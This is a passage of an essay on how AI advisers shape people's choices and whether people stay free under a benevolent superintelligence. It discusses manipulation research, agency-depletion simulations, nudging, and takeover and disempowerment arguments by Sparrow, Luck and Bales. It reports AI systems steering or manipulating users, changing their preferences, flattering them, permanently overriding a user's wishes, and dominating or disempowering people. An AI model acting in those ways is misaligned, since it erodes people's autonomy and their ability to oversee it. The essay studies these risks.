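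Daniel has a better case when Ruth passes on something he told her in confidence, and the strongest case when the AI writes to him in her name. If he spends an evening explaining why he feels neglected, and she pastes each message into the chatbot and sends back its drafts, he is really trying to persuade the chatbot. He might get wiser and kinder replies than Ruth would have written, but he would be wrong about whom he was talking to. If he used a chatbot too, the two chatbots might produce a sensible compromise without Daniel and Ruth understanding each other.

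### Who found the words

The value of an apology depends partly on what the recipient learns from it. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth understands why she hurt him. She has an 80% chance of writing a good apology if she understands, and a 20% chance if she doesn't. A good apology should then raise his confidence that she understands to 80%.

Now suppose she uses an AI that writes a good apology 95% of the time, whether or not she understands. If Daniel knows she used it, the apology gives him no evidence that she understands, and his confidence stays at 50%. If he thinks it equally likely that she used the AI or wrote the apology alone, his confidence rises to about 60%. So people who write their own apologies are also worse off, because their partners can no longer be sure that they did.

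Ruth could avoid this problem by apologising in person, or by changing how she behaves over the following months. But even if Daniel were certain that she loved him, he might still want her to have worked out for herself what she did wrong, because that is a way of paying attention to him. Pranav Khadpe, one of Cheng's co-authors, makes the related point in Education Week that some social effort is meant to be hard. If an AI does this work for Ruth, the apology may be better but lack the attention that Daniel wanted.

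Still, people don't always have to find their own words. Couples marry with vows that are centuries old, and nobody complains, because what matters is that they mean them. Someone who is apologising in a second language, or who freezes whenever she has to talk about feelings, may express herself more truthfully with help. *LLMs as Oracles* distinguishes polishing a message from deciding what it should say. If Ruth knows what she is sorry for but can't put it into words, she loses little by getting help. If she asks the AI what she ought to be sorry for, she could still think about its answer until she sees that it is right, as she might after talking to a good friend. But if she just sends the answer to Daniel, she is apologising without understanding what she did wrong.

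The same goes for the question Ruth asked on that Saturday. The chatbot may be right that she should leave, and she may be happier for following its advice. Nobody is entitled to know why she voted for the transport levy, but after six years Daniel can reasonably expect her to tell him why she is leaving. If she leaves only because the chatbot is usually right, she will have no reason of her own to give him, and he will have had no chance to answer the chatbot's reasons.

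## Whether a well-meaning adviser can avoid shaping people

An adviser that never flattered anyone and didn't favor particular careers would still have to decide what to mention first, and that choice alone can change what people do.

Ruth's niece Ines is in her second year at university and can't decide between law and teaching. She asks a chatbot to describe both. If it begins with salaries, she reads that lawyers usually earn much more and starts thinking about her student loan. By the time she reads about the long hours, they seem worth accepting. If it begins with an ordinary working week, she pictures herself in a classroom, remembers a summer she spent coaching children, and decides that she could live on less. Both answers contain the same true facts, but the first leads her to choose law and the second leads her to choose teaching.

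### The argument in four premises

1. Every useful answer selects from the true things an adviser could say, and puts them in some order.
2. The selection affects what the person chooses.
3. A capable adviser foresees that effect.
4. An adviser that foresees where each possible answer would lead, and picks one, settles the outcome whatever its motives.

If all four are true, a benevolent AI would choose Ines's career even if it wanted to leave the choice to her.

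The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is only sometimes true. A student who has wanted to teach since she was ten will teach whatever the adviser says. Koralus, who posed the earlier dilemma about losing either agency or autonomy, points out that psychologists struggle to find wording changes that reliably alter people's choices, and that experience weakens some of the best-known effects. Choosing which arguments to present can influence people much more, at least when they are undecided, as Anthropic's coin-toss experiment showed.

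The last two premises are matters of degree. Suppose that 70 of 100 students like Ines choose law after the salary-first answer, and 35 after the other one. If putting salary first turns nobody away from law, the order determines whether 35 of them choose it, and the other 65 make the same choice either way. An adviser only shifts the odds unless it can identify those 35, in which case its choice of order decides each one's career.

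A benevolent adviser may have no good reason to tell Ines one thing before another. If law would make her miserable, the adviser has a reason to begin with daily life in law. But if she would do equally well in either career, concern for her good gives it no reason to prefer one order, though it still has to use one.

### Four ways out

The adviser could toss a coin to decide the order. It would then no longer pick Ines's career, so the fourth premise would be false. But she would have no more say than before, because her career would depend on the coin toss instead. Randomising does more for society than for Ines, because it stops one adviser from pushing every undecided student the same way.

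If the adviser tried to tell her everything about two professions, she would stop reading before the end, so the order of the information would affect what she learned. A side-by-side table would weaken that effect, but the adviser would still choose which points to compare.

It could first ask her whether pay or daily work matters more to her. This works well if she knows. If she doesn't, the question may lead her to see the decision as a trade-off between money and enjoyment, when she might otherwise have thought about where she wants to live.

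Finally, the adviser could refuse to answer. Ines would then hear mostly from her father, a lawyer, and an adviser that knows this can foresee that its silence will lead her to choose law. Whether the adviser has settled the outcome depends on whether allowing something differs from doing it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that the distinction makes sense. Koralus replies that governments, at least, have to draw it, because a liberal state must leave alone many things it could prevent. The same seems true of an AI that talks to a billion people. If it were responsible for every choice it could have changed by speaking, it would have to manage everyone's life. So an AI can avoid shaping people by refusing to answer, but this fails students who have no lawyer or teacher in the family to ask.

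*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how little an AI could do if it had to avoid all objectionable influence. The paper models a person whose standards can change, partly because of what the AI does, and compares eight possible aims for the AI. Each aim either permits influence the person may not want or is so cautious that the AI can often do nothing. The most cautious aim allows a course of action only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. If Ines would object to the salary-first answer after becoming a teacher, and to the other answer after becoming a lawyer, the AI can give neither. Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that AI should stay silent. People want a tutor or a therapist to influence them, and they often manage to help one another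 acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count.

### Intending, persuading and manipulating

An adviser's motives may not change which career Ines chooses, but they can change whether it has wronged her. A doctor can foresee that a diagnosis will frighten a patient without intending to frighten them. Suppose Ines's adviser begins with salaries, expecting that this will lead her into law. To test whether it intends that result, imagine it learned that beginning with salaries would lead her into teaching instead. If it would still begin with salaries because she had asked about repaying her loan, it foresees her choice but doesn't intend it. If it would change the order, it was trying to get her into law.

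This test is difficult to apply to a real system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for AI systems, but its definitions assume that the system chooses well by using a model of causes and effects. It is unclear how far language models do that.

The philosopher Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, explains why intention can matter even though no way of presenting a choice is neutral. In his example, a man keeps kosher but finds bacon hard to resist. A cafeteria owner who wants to help puts the bacon away from eye level, and the man doesn't take it. He was free to take it, and he lived by his own commitments, but a good explanation of why he didn't take it has to mention the owner. Enoch holds that full autonomy requires people to live by their commitments because the choice was theirs, much as an archer gets full credit only if the arrow hits because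 of her skill. If the owner had put the bacon there for no particular reason, its position would usually be part of the background, and the man's autonomy would suffer less or not at all.

Enoch treats this loss as a matter of degree. An employer who gives staff good reasons to save, but uses a deep voice because people supposedly trust deep voices, is partly persuading and partly nudging them. Simply telling the man that a dish contains bacon does not reduce his autonomy, because he can use the fact in his own reasoning. By this standard, the adviser can tell Ines what lawyers earn without reducing her autonomy, but it reduces her autonomy somewhat if it puts the figure first to make her a lawyer.

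That second case may also be manipulation. Under a common definition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), manipulation means influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion instead uses honest, rational arguments, so that people genuinely endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that a rational persuader is open about its goals. An adviser could tell Ines that it thinks law would suit her, explain why, and give the best reasons against it. This would still influence her, perhaps strongly, but she could judge the adviser's case for herself.

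A benevolent adviser can avoid manipulating people even where it can't avoid influencing them. Good aims don't guarantee this. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that persuasion meant to improve people's health or learning can still use manipulative means. Definitions of manipulation that depend on intention can also miss problematic influence that nobody intended. For example, a chatbot might push students towards law by beginning with salaries because earlier users liked such answers, even though it had no goal of producing more lawyers and its developer didn't intend to.

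### When serving people's wishes changes them

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems that try to do what people intend will change those intentions. Researchers often assume that a person first wants something and the AI then finds a way to provide it. Mitelut and colleagues add that the AI can also affect what the person wants, so it can satisfy people either by solving their problems or by leading them to want something easier to provide. They expect systems that optimise for approval to settle on the easier route, without deceiving anyone or seeking power.

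People might not notice, because they can feel in control without being in control. According to the neuroscience theories that Mitelut and colleagues describe, the feeling comes largely from a match between what a person expected or intended and what happened. If Ines intends to become a lawyer and becomes one, she will feel in control wherever the intention came from.

They therefore want AI systems to protect agency as a separate goal. They define a person's agency at time *t* as the total value of the goals open to her:

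*F*(*t*) = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ)

Here *f* scores each goal by how much it would contribute to the person's long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Any action by the AI can change these scores. Adding up the new scores would let a large gain in one goal justify the loss of another, so the method multiplies the score of any goal that has become worse by a penalty factor. The AI then picks the action with the highest sum of two terms: how well the person would judge the action, given what she intends, and the penalised total for everyone the action affects.

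Suppose law scores 10 for Ines and teaching scores 8, for a total of 18. An answer that raises law to 15 and lowers teaching to 4 would increase the plain total to 19. With a penalty factor of 0.25, the 4 counts as only 1, so the total is 16 and giving the answer looks worse than saying nothing.

However, the formula fails in the case that worried Mitelut and colleagues most. If an answer raises law to 20 and rules out teaching, teaching scores 0, and 0 times any penalty factor is still 0. The total is 20, so this term counts in the answer's favour. Penalising the size of the drop would fix this. A harder problem is that an AI would have to decide which of Ines's options deserved protection, because the definition counts only goals that promote well-being, and Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more and more of the evaluating.

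### A small push in one direction

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger by simulating a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that pay equally well in the long run. For example, one always pays 1, and another pays 100 but only 1% of the time.

In the first simulation, a learning algorithm watches the person choose at random and estimates the value of each option. Chance makes its estimates of the riskier options fluctuate, so over 10,000 choices it ranked one option top 31% of the time and another only 18%, when it should have favoured none. In the second, there is no AI, and random outside influences change how much the person values each of the four options. The person mostly keeps choosing all four.

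The third simulation adds an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation makes the person value that option slightly more, by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. By the end, the person gets all their rewards from a single option.

Such a small push can matter because it is always in the same direction. If each random influence has a size of 1 and is equally likely to go up or down, 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100, because most cancel out. Ten thousand pushes of 0.005 add up to 50. With only 100 of each, the random influences would typically add up to about 10 and the pushes to 0.5. So this effect should worry someone who consults an AI ten times a day for years much more than someone who asks it about one career decision.

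The AI in this simulation knows what the person values, has no aims of its own and forces nothing on anyone. When Mitelut and colleagues stopped it from updating its picture of the person's values, the person's choices still narrowed, but less. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option preserved the choices, though the researchers call this result trivial.

The simulations show what could happen if recommendations make people value the recommended option more. They don't show an AI learning that it benefits from changing people, because the researchers built that change into the model. It is also unclear how much the simulated person has lost, since the four options were equally good. People often narrow their options on purpose, for example when they marry or train for a profession.

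A cap would be much harder to apply to Ines. Researchers can rerun a simulation without the AI, but nobody can know exactly what she would have valued if she had never asked. A cap might also stop an adviser from correcting her mistaken belief that teachers never get promoted.

Mitelut and colleagues admit that their proposal doesn't ensure an AI will pursue the goals its designers set. They accept that no system could calculate its effects on everyone's future options, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a rough substitute. Even this check would make AI slower and more expensive. They agree in part that AI is unlikely to change basic drives such as hunger. They don't settle who should decide whether people may give up most of their agency for a safe and predictable life.

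### What later work found

Carroll and colleagues support the central claim but narrow it. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he came to believe them. A system that scores each moment by his preferences at the time loses 100 points the first time it shows him a conspiracy theory and gains 100 each time after that. Its total score is positive from the third showing onwards, so it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he is satisfied with the service.

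However, they show that the incentive depends on the circumstances. A system that plans only a step or two ahead would not influence Bob. Influence can also make users trust a system less, as clickbait does, so a system that plans further ahead may avoid it. This counts against Mitelut and colleagues' view that AI systems will necessarily change people. But judging everything by a person's original preferences does not solve the problem. A therapy chatbot built that way might keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them at the start.

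These are models of what AI systems have an incentive to do. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 language models actually responded to 3,000 simulated requests. In one type of test, a user had to choose between an unusual priority, such as a liking for palindromes, and a conventional one, such as money. The researchers checked whether the model respected the unusual priority or steered the user towards the conventional one. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall across the six behaviours tested, but least on this one. The results show that models steer users, but because the users were simulated, they don't show whether people follow.

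*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing their emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasted.

### From nudges to soft control

Governments and employers already shape choices deliberately through nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. A common example is enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Sunstein defends nudging with an argument much like the one about Ines. He argues that every choice has to be presented in some way, so nudges are inevitable and objecting to them in general is pointless.

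Koralus thinks this confuses having a structure with having a designer. Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew up without a planner. He thinks the difference matters because unplanned systems such as markets and science let many people try different things and learn from the results. A planner's default depends on one picture of how the world works. Old company pensions, for example, required few decisions from employees, which probably left them less prepared when pensions changed and they had to plan for themselves. A new default may suit them now but leave them unprepared if pensions change again.

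AI could extend nudging from the occasional form people fill in to almost every decision they make. It could also tailor each nudge to the person, which Sunstein sees as an advantage because a default that helps people on average may harm some of them. Koralus sees a loss of accountability, because if one shopper gets a warning about sugar and the next doesn't, they have no shared experience to object to. People also partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an AI that framed most of their decisions would influence the standards they used to judge it. Koralus calls the likely result "soft totalitarianism", even if the people running the system mean well.

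This is a philosophical argument about a possible future. It applies most clearly to a centrally controlled system that has a policy to promote. Koralus doubts that anyone would freely buy an assistant that showed them gruesome health warnings. If people could choose among many assistants with different outlooks, some of the variety he values would survive. But having many brands would help less if, as he warns, their models are highly correlated.

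### Whether questions steer too

Koralus takes a good philosophy tutor as his model for an AI that inquires jointly with its users. In his example, a student believes that knowledge is justified true belief, and the tutor responds with a familiar puzzle. Does someone know the time if she reads it correctly from a watch that, unknown to her, has stopped? Most people say no, and many then give up the definition. A student who does so has changed her mind by her own standards, even though the tutor raised the question.

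On this view, a judgement belongs to a person if it would survive the questions she could reasonably be expected to consider. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, needn't ask whether another table has better company. The tutor makes sure the student faces the central questions, and counts it as a success if she answers them differently from the tutor.

Koralus admits that questions can steer people too. A food delivery app might ask a hurried customer whether she has seen what is popular today. Afraid of missing out, she drops the fish and vegetables she would have chosen on reflection. A tutor's opinions also influence which questions the tutor asks. He concludes that the AI must itself be trying to find the truth and to help the user reach a view that will last. His remedy therefore depends on the adviser's aims, which the user can't easily check.

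*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested something close to this remedy. The researchers asked 200 US adults to advise other people on real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

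Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal interests relative to social commitments than the others did, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. All three chatbots moved people in much the same direction. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they had shifted. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI.

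The participants were advising strangers, and their advice didn't become detectably more alike, so the study doesn't show that the shift changed anyone's decision. The chatbots also weren't the kind of trained tutors Koralus has in mind. But people's priorities shifted even though the chatbots were instructed not to steer them. A shift that lasts an hour could still matter if Ines accepts a place at law school during that hour.

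Questions can reduce an adviser's influence without removing it. An adviser who asks Ines whether she would still choose law if it paid no more than teaching is favouring teaching, while asking how she would feel about never owning a home favours law. If she has thought hard about both questions, their order should matter less. Suppose that 55 of 100 such students choose law when the money question comes first, and 50 when it comes second. The adviser's choice of order would then decide five careers, compared with 35 before. Those five students may have no settled preference for the adviser to discover.

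### Parents, teachers and markets

People have never formed their values alone. Parents tell some stories about work and leave out others, teachers encourage some pupils more than others, and wages draw people towards certain jobs. Ines's father has probably influenced her more than any chatbot could in one conversation. If she can still run her own life under his influence, it seems unfair to object to the influence of an AI that knows more about both careers and has no stake in her choice.

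The comparison also shows what some people would lose without AI advice. A student whose parents never finished school could learn from a chatbot much of what a child of lawyers hears about the profession over 20 years of family dinners.

It is less reassuring about society as a whole. A father influences a few children and a teacher perhaps a few thousand over a career, whereas a popular chatbot talks to a billion people about nearly everything. Reach alone might not matter if chatbots differed as much as human advisers do, but the models that overrated AI careers mostly shared the same bias, and the three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' study shifted people's priorities in similar directions. Ines can also see where her father's bias comes from, and her mother may be there to disagree with him.

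Markets reach as many people as AI does and can push them all the same way, as when high pay in law attracts students everywhere. But no single person sets most wages or knows how each student will respond to them. When too many people become lawyers, pay may fall and students may look elsewhere. If a chatbot tends to mention salaries first, that tendency doesn't correct itself in this way unless someone notices it.

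The biggest difference between AI and human advisers may eventually be foresight. Ines's father can only guess what a remark about money will do to her. An AI with records of millions of similar conversations might predict it well, and then it could no longer claim not to know its effect. It is unclear how close AI is to this. Mitelut and colleagues cite brain-scan studies that predicted simple choices, such as which hand a person would use to press a button, several seconds ahead and better than chance. Predicting how one paragraph will affect a career is much harder, and today's chatbots may have little idea which students they are swaying.

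If an adviser could foresee that Ines would choose law after one answer and teaching after the other, it could also tell her so, which her father can't. She would learn that her preference isn't settled, and that a week in a school and a week in a law office might help her more than another answer. This would influence her too, perhaps towards putting off the decision, but she would know how it had done so.

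## Whether people are free under a benevolent AI that has power over them

If an AI adviser told Ines how each answer would sway her, it would be leaving the decision to her. But if it could also make the decision for her at any time, and held back only because it meant well, whether she was free would depend on what freedom is. The question matters most for an AI that runs a government, because citizens can't stop dealing with it and turn to someone else.

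### The kind master

On one long-standing view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* tests this view with the example of a slave owner who may whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. By this definition, his slaves are largely free, and freer than a cruel owner's slaves. A slave who learned to read his owner's moods and please him would also become freer over time. He would be better off, but many people find it absurd to call that freedom.

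Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the alternative, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It could interfere with what the other does.
2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. That power covers at least some of the choices open to the other.

The kind owner meets all three conditions even if he never uses the whip. So do a colony's distant rulers, even if they hardly govern it. If the colony wins independence, its new government may pass more laws than the empire did, yet most people would say the colony has become freer.

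"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, not random, so a slave who can predict everything his owner will do still lives under arbitrary power. Philosophers disagree about what counts as control. On a procedural account, publicly known rules that reliably limit the power are enough. On a democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If she asks for them tonight and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

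Critics reply that non-domination is only a secure form of non-interference. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the kind owner will interfere with a slave this year, and the same chance that a police officer will unlawfully interfere with a citizen. If only the odds matter, the slave and the citizen are equally free. Pettit would disagree, because the law limits the officer's power, whereas the slave is safe only while his owner stays kind. Goldwater's *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020) also disputes Pettit's use of the kind master. One could reply that the law already interferes with the slave, for instance by sending patrols after him if he leaves, so the view of freedom as non-interference can explain why he is unfree.

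This dispute matters for AI because unwelcome interference would be very unlikely under a reliably benevolent AI. If freedom depends on how likely such interference is, people living under that AI could be about as free as anyone has ever been.

### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many people who worry about such a future have tried to work out how to make AI friendly. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's account of freedom to argue that friendliness would not be enough. He assumes for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

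A benevolent AI with power over people could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. By Philip Pettit's definition, the AI dominates them by having that capacity, even if it never uses it. People could do much as they liked, but only because the AI allowed it.

On this account, power is compatible with freedom only if people can effectively contest how it is used. Sparrow says it must be "hostage to reason". A government must justify its decisions in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. If a taxpayer appeals against a tax decision, a tribunal can overrule the tax office. A superintelligence might hear the appeal more patiently than any tribunal, but nobody could make it act on the result. Even under conservatorship, Krook's model for life under an AGI, a judge can end the arrangement.

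Sparrow's argument assumes that nobody could stop the AI. He takes this premise from people who worry about making AI friendly, and who care about its motives because they expect it to outwit any attempt to limit its power. If they are wrong, and people could switch it off against its will, his argument doesn't apply.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without bowing and scraping, even if one is rich and the other poor. He expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

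The test is a poor guide to AI because it works only if people can usually sense accurately who has power over them. The analysts in Anthropic's coin-toss experiment misjudged how much their agent had swayed them, and many users find chatbots warm and obliging. People might feel entirely at ease with an AI that could ruin them. Sparrow's argument avoids this problem because it depends on what the AI could do, regardless of how people feel about it.

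Sparrow concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all, and that working on friendliness is a distraction. That goes further than his argument supports. If a superintelligence is coming anyway, a friendly master is much better than a hostile one, just as a kind slave owner is better than a cruel one. Sparrow also allows that people might in some circumstances do well to accept life as an AI's pets, so he identifies a drawback of superintelligence without showing that it always outweighs the benefits.

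### Benevolent, obedient or unable to do harm

Sparrow argues that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator, and that the same is true of a friendly AI. If Ruth can tell the agent holding back her breakup text to send it anyway, the agent has only delayed her, and she might even have asked for the delay, as Andrea asked Bob. But if the agent can refuse for good, it dominates her, even if it is right that she would regret the message.

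The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service under an elected parliament. Sparrow accepts that people can often use AI as a tool in this way. But a civil service that parliament could never discipline would obey only for as long as it chose to. This objection is much weaker when the AI is less capable. If a city council can switch off the system that allocates its transport budget and go back to doing the job itself, the council is still in charge.

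Developers might instead try to build an AI that never wants to act against people. But if the AI could still do so once its wishes changed, Sparrow says, people would depend on those wishes. He accepts that people could stay free if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against them, but he doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence. Fixed motives might also preserve a mistaken idea of what is good for people. And he suggests that an AI with this limit might not be a genuine agent, or genuinely intelligent.

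The last doubt is weak because, as Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, a direct reply to Sparrow, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are no less agents for it. The practical doubts are more serious. There is also the question of who would control the limit. On the procedural account, a publicly known limit that always held would prevent the AI's power from being arbitrary, but on the democratic account it would do so only if the people living under the AI could also change the limit.

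### Whether people should want complete freedom

Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overrule or remove him. If domination is reason enough not to want a friendly AI, people should also want there to be no God, whether or not they believe in one. Luck looks for a relevant difference between God and such an AI and finds none.

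Luck responds by denying that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI has made people rich, decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI unable to act against human wishes would let this happen, while one that could dominate people would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better. He says people should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as they can under something that interferes only when it is right to do so. He compares this with childhood, since most people think parents should have some power over their children that the children can't control.

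Luck doesn't deny that the AI would dominate people, so he and Sparrow mainly disagree about how much that matters. Luck's examples support only some kinds of power. The aliens are innocent third parties, and most people accept that someone should be able to stop a murderer. It doesn't follow that anything should have power over whether Ruth takes a job. Parents' power ends when their children grow up, but people would never become the AI's equals. Luck doesn't claim that people are too immature to govern themselves, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would interfere only when it should.

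### Whether an adviser has this power

A chatbot that only gives advice can interfere in Ruth's choices by lying about them, even though it can't arrest her or empty her bank account. If Ines's chatbot told her that the deadline for teacher training had passed when it hadn't, she would lose the option of applying. The chatbot has something close to the power that Pettit describes if she can't tell when it is lying and has nobody else to ask, but much less if she can phone the college. A chatbot's power over its users therefore grows as they stop consulting other people, even if its advice stays honest.

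Superior knowledge can also give an adviser power. Queloz (2025) stresses this imbalance in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, a critique of personalised AI advisers. When a user says what she really values, the AI can answer that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she may find that hard to resist. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, whether it comes from an AI, thirty friends or her own diary.

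The AI's record is comparable to a diary only if she can read all of it. An AI with thousands of conversations to draw on can choose which 132 to mention, whereas 30 friends each choose for themselves what to remember. So the evidence gives the AI less power over her if she can search the full record and find the occasions it left out.

Queloz also worries that personal advice turns political problems into private ones. If the council cuts Ruth's evening bus, her adviser might help her budget for taxis when she could have joined her neighbours' protest. That would protect whoever had power over the buses. Lang answers that a personalised adviser would help her protest if she cared about that. This is true, but she might start to care about it only after talking to her neighbours.

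### The company behind the AI

The power that limits people's freedom may belong to the companies behind an AI rather than to the AI itself. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media already give technology companies unaccountable power, because the companies can influence users who have no comparable power over them. These companies operate across borders and change their products quickly, so states struggle to hold them to account. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he acts with the algorithm in mind, a little like a slave who watches his owner's moods.

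The comparison is strained, because a man who wants to avoid advertisements can buy the ring in a shop. But domination comes in degrees, and a company that runs the assistant someone uses for work, money and family matters has much more power over them than an advertiser does.

Hamilton also discusses a contrary argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could make people freer. They argue that an algorithm can't be a master because it has no will, and that it doesn't decide differently because it is hungry or proud. It also leaves officials less room to apply the rules as they please. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to approve loans, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, because otherwise the algorithm may just carry out the will of its makers.

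Lang thinks a well-designed personal adviser, once paired with a user, would take in information only from that user. Outsiders, including its maker, could then influence it only through basic assumptions built in at the start, such as rules of logic. He grants that it would be hard to verify that a company had kept to this design. On Pettit's account, a company that can change the adviser with an update has power over the user even if it never does so.

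If developers answer Sparrow by keeping a powerful AI under tighter control, people have less to fear from the AI but depend more on the company that controls it. They gain freedom only if they can hold that company to account.

### How much power it would take

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what would have to be true for powerful AI to disempower people. Having power over people doesn't always disempower them. A good basketball coach has power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays where, but they consent to this and benefit from it. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power and distinguishes it from two other losses.

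| Form of disempowerment | What people lose | What would make it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination that the AI never exercises | Protection from its power | AI systems able to control people if they tried |
| Active domination | Control over what they do | A motive to control people, such as a need for their labour or a fear of their resistance |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good life | Goals so large that the AI never has enough resources or control |
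| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's say in how civilisation develops | Goals that cover vast stretches of time and space |

Sparrow's conclusion concerns the first row, and Bales agrees that it would follow fairly easily if capable AI systems ran armies and economies. The other rows depend on further conditions. An AI would gain by controlling people only if it were strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to want their work or fear their anger, and AI may never pass through such a stage. It would also have to gain more from force than from trade. An AI could still harm people without controlling them by taking resources they needed, but one with modest goals would have little reason to take so much. In 2024, Bales considered the arguments for the most radical outcomes speculative.

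Bales assumes that the AI doesn't care whether people flourish. A benevolent AI would not want to incapacitate anyone. But if it aimed at the good of everyone, including people not yet born, its goals would be about as broad as possible. It would then have a strong motive to take over the decisions that shape civilisation, since people make many of them badly. So benevolence could make incapacitation less likely and disenfranchisement more likely. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep the Earth and flourish there while AI decides what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

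### The case for better judges

Some people would welcome that. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should aim for something like the AI-run utopia that 80,000 Hours considers possible. He proposes that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided that it reasons carefully about ethics and changes its values when it finds good arguments for doing so. Adelstein wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

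The essay argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, because developers can train it to be good, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. AI could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to handle crises that develop too quickly for human officials. Almost every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as torturing prisoners or exploiting foreigners, and it would be surprising if ours did not. People may be making such a mistake now by ignoring the suffering of wild animals, or may later mistreat huge numbers of conscious digital minds. Better advice might not prevent such mistakes, since many people who decide that eating meat is wrong still eat it.

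Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the objection that this would disenfranchise people. Voters already hand decisions to representatives, and each generation eventually hands them to the next. Democracy may be valuable only because it tends to produce good decisions. If conscious digital minds come to outnumber people, denying them political rights would exclude far more beings than it protected. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI managed the rest of space.

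The essay sets demanding conditions for a handover. AI must first show that it has no hidden motives, is good at philosophy, has stable preferences and can make smaller decisions well. The claim that AI is already nicer than people is less convincing, because niceness can be flattery. Claude took the user's side too readily in a quarter of the relationship conversations that Anthropic studied.

Readers responding on Forethought's newsletter raised the more serious problem that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind in a way that nobody can rewrite a person's. They could build a virtuous AI, wait until it was running every institution, and then change it. If digital minds could vote, their owners could produce millions of voters. Bentham's Bulldog answered that an AI controlled by a corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so the proposal wouldn't apply to it. But an AI could pass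 every test when it was given power and still come under the control of bad actors ten years later.

Another reader partly defended the proposal, arguing that most people already have almost no say in how their country is run but still run their own lives, and that they might have more agency under a kind AI emperor than they do now. This is a good reply to the view that losing political power means losing everything, but it doesn't answer Pettit, because the emperor could take that agency away. A third reader quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on a marsh pheasant that would rather walk a hundred steps for a drink than live like a king in a cage.

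### What a veto is worth

People could let AI decide but keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make decisions worse, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would play worse if a beginner could veto his moves. That is true if the AI is as good as everyone hopes. Suppose it makes 100 decisions, 95 good and five bad, and voters veto ten of the good ones and two of the bad ones. If a good decision counts as 1, a bad one as −1 and a vetoed one as 0, the veto lowers the total from 90 to 82.

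Suppose somebody might have captured the AI, in which case all 100 decisions would be disasters worth −10 each. If voters stopped half of them, the veto would prevent a loss of 500. The veto is then worth having if the chance of capture is above about 1.6% (8/508). Carlsen's beginner doesn't need this protection, because nobody will take control of Carlsen and losing a chess game does no harm.

This calculation supports a veto only if people could enforce it when the AI, or whoever has captured the AI, wants to ignore it. If Sparrow is right about superintelligence, the veto would work only with a benevolent AI that respected it.

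### A government that voters can remove

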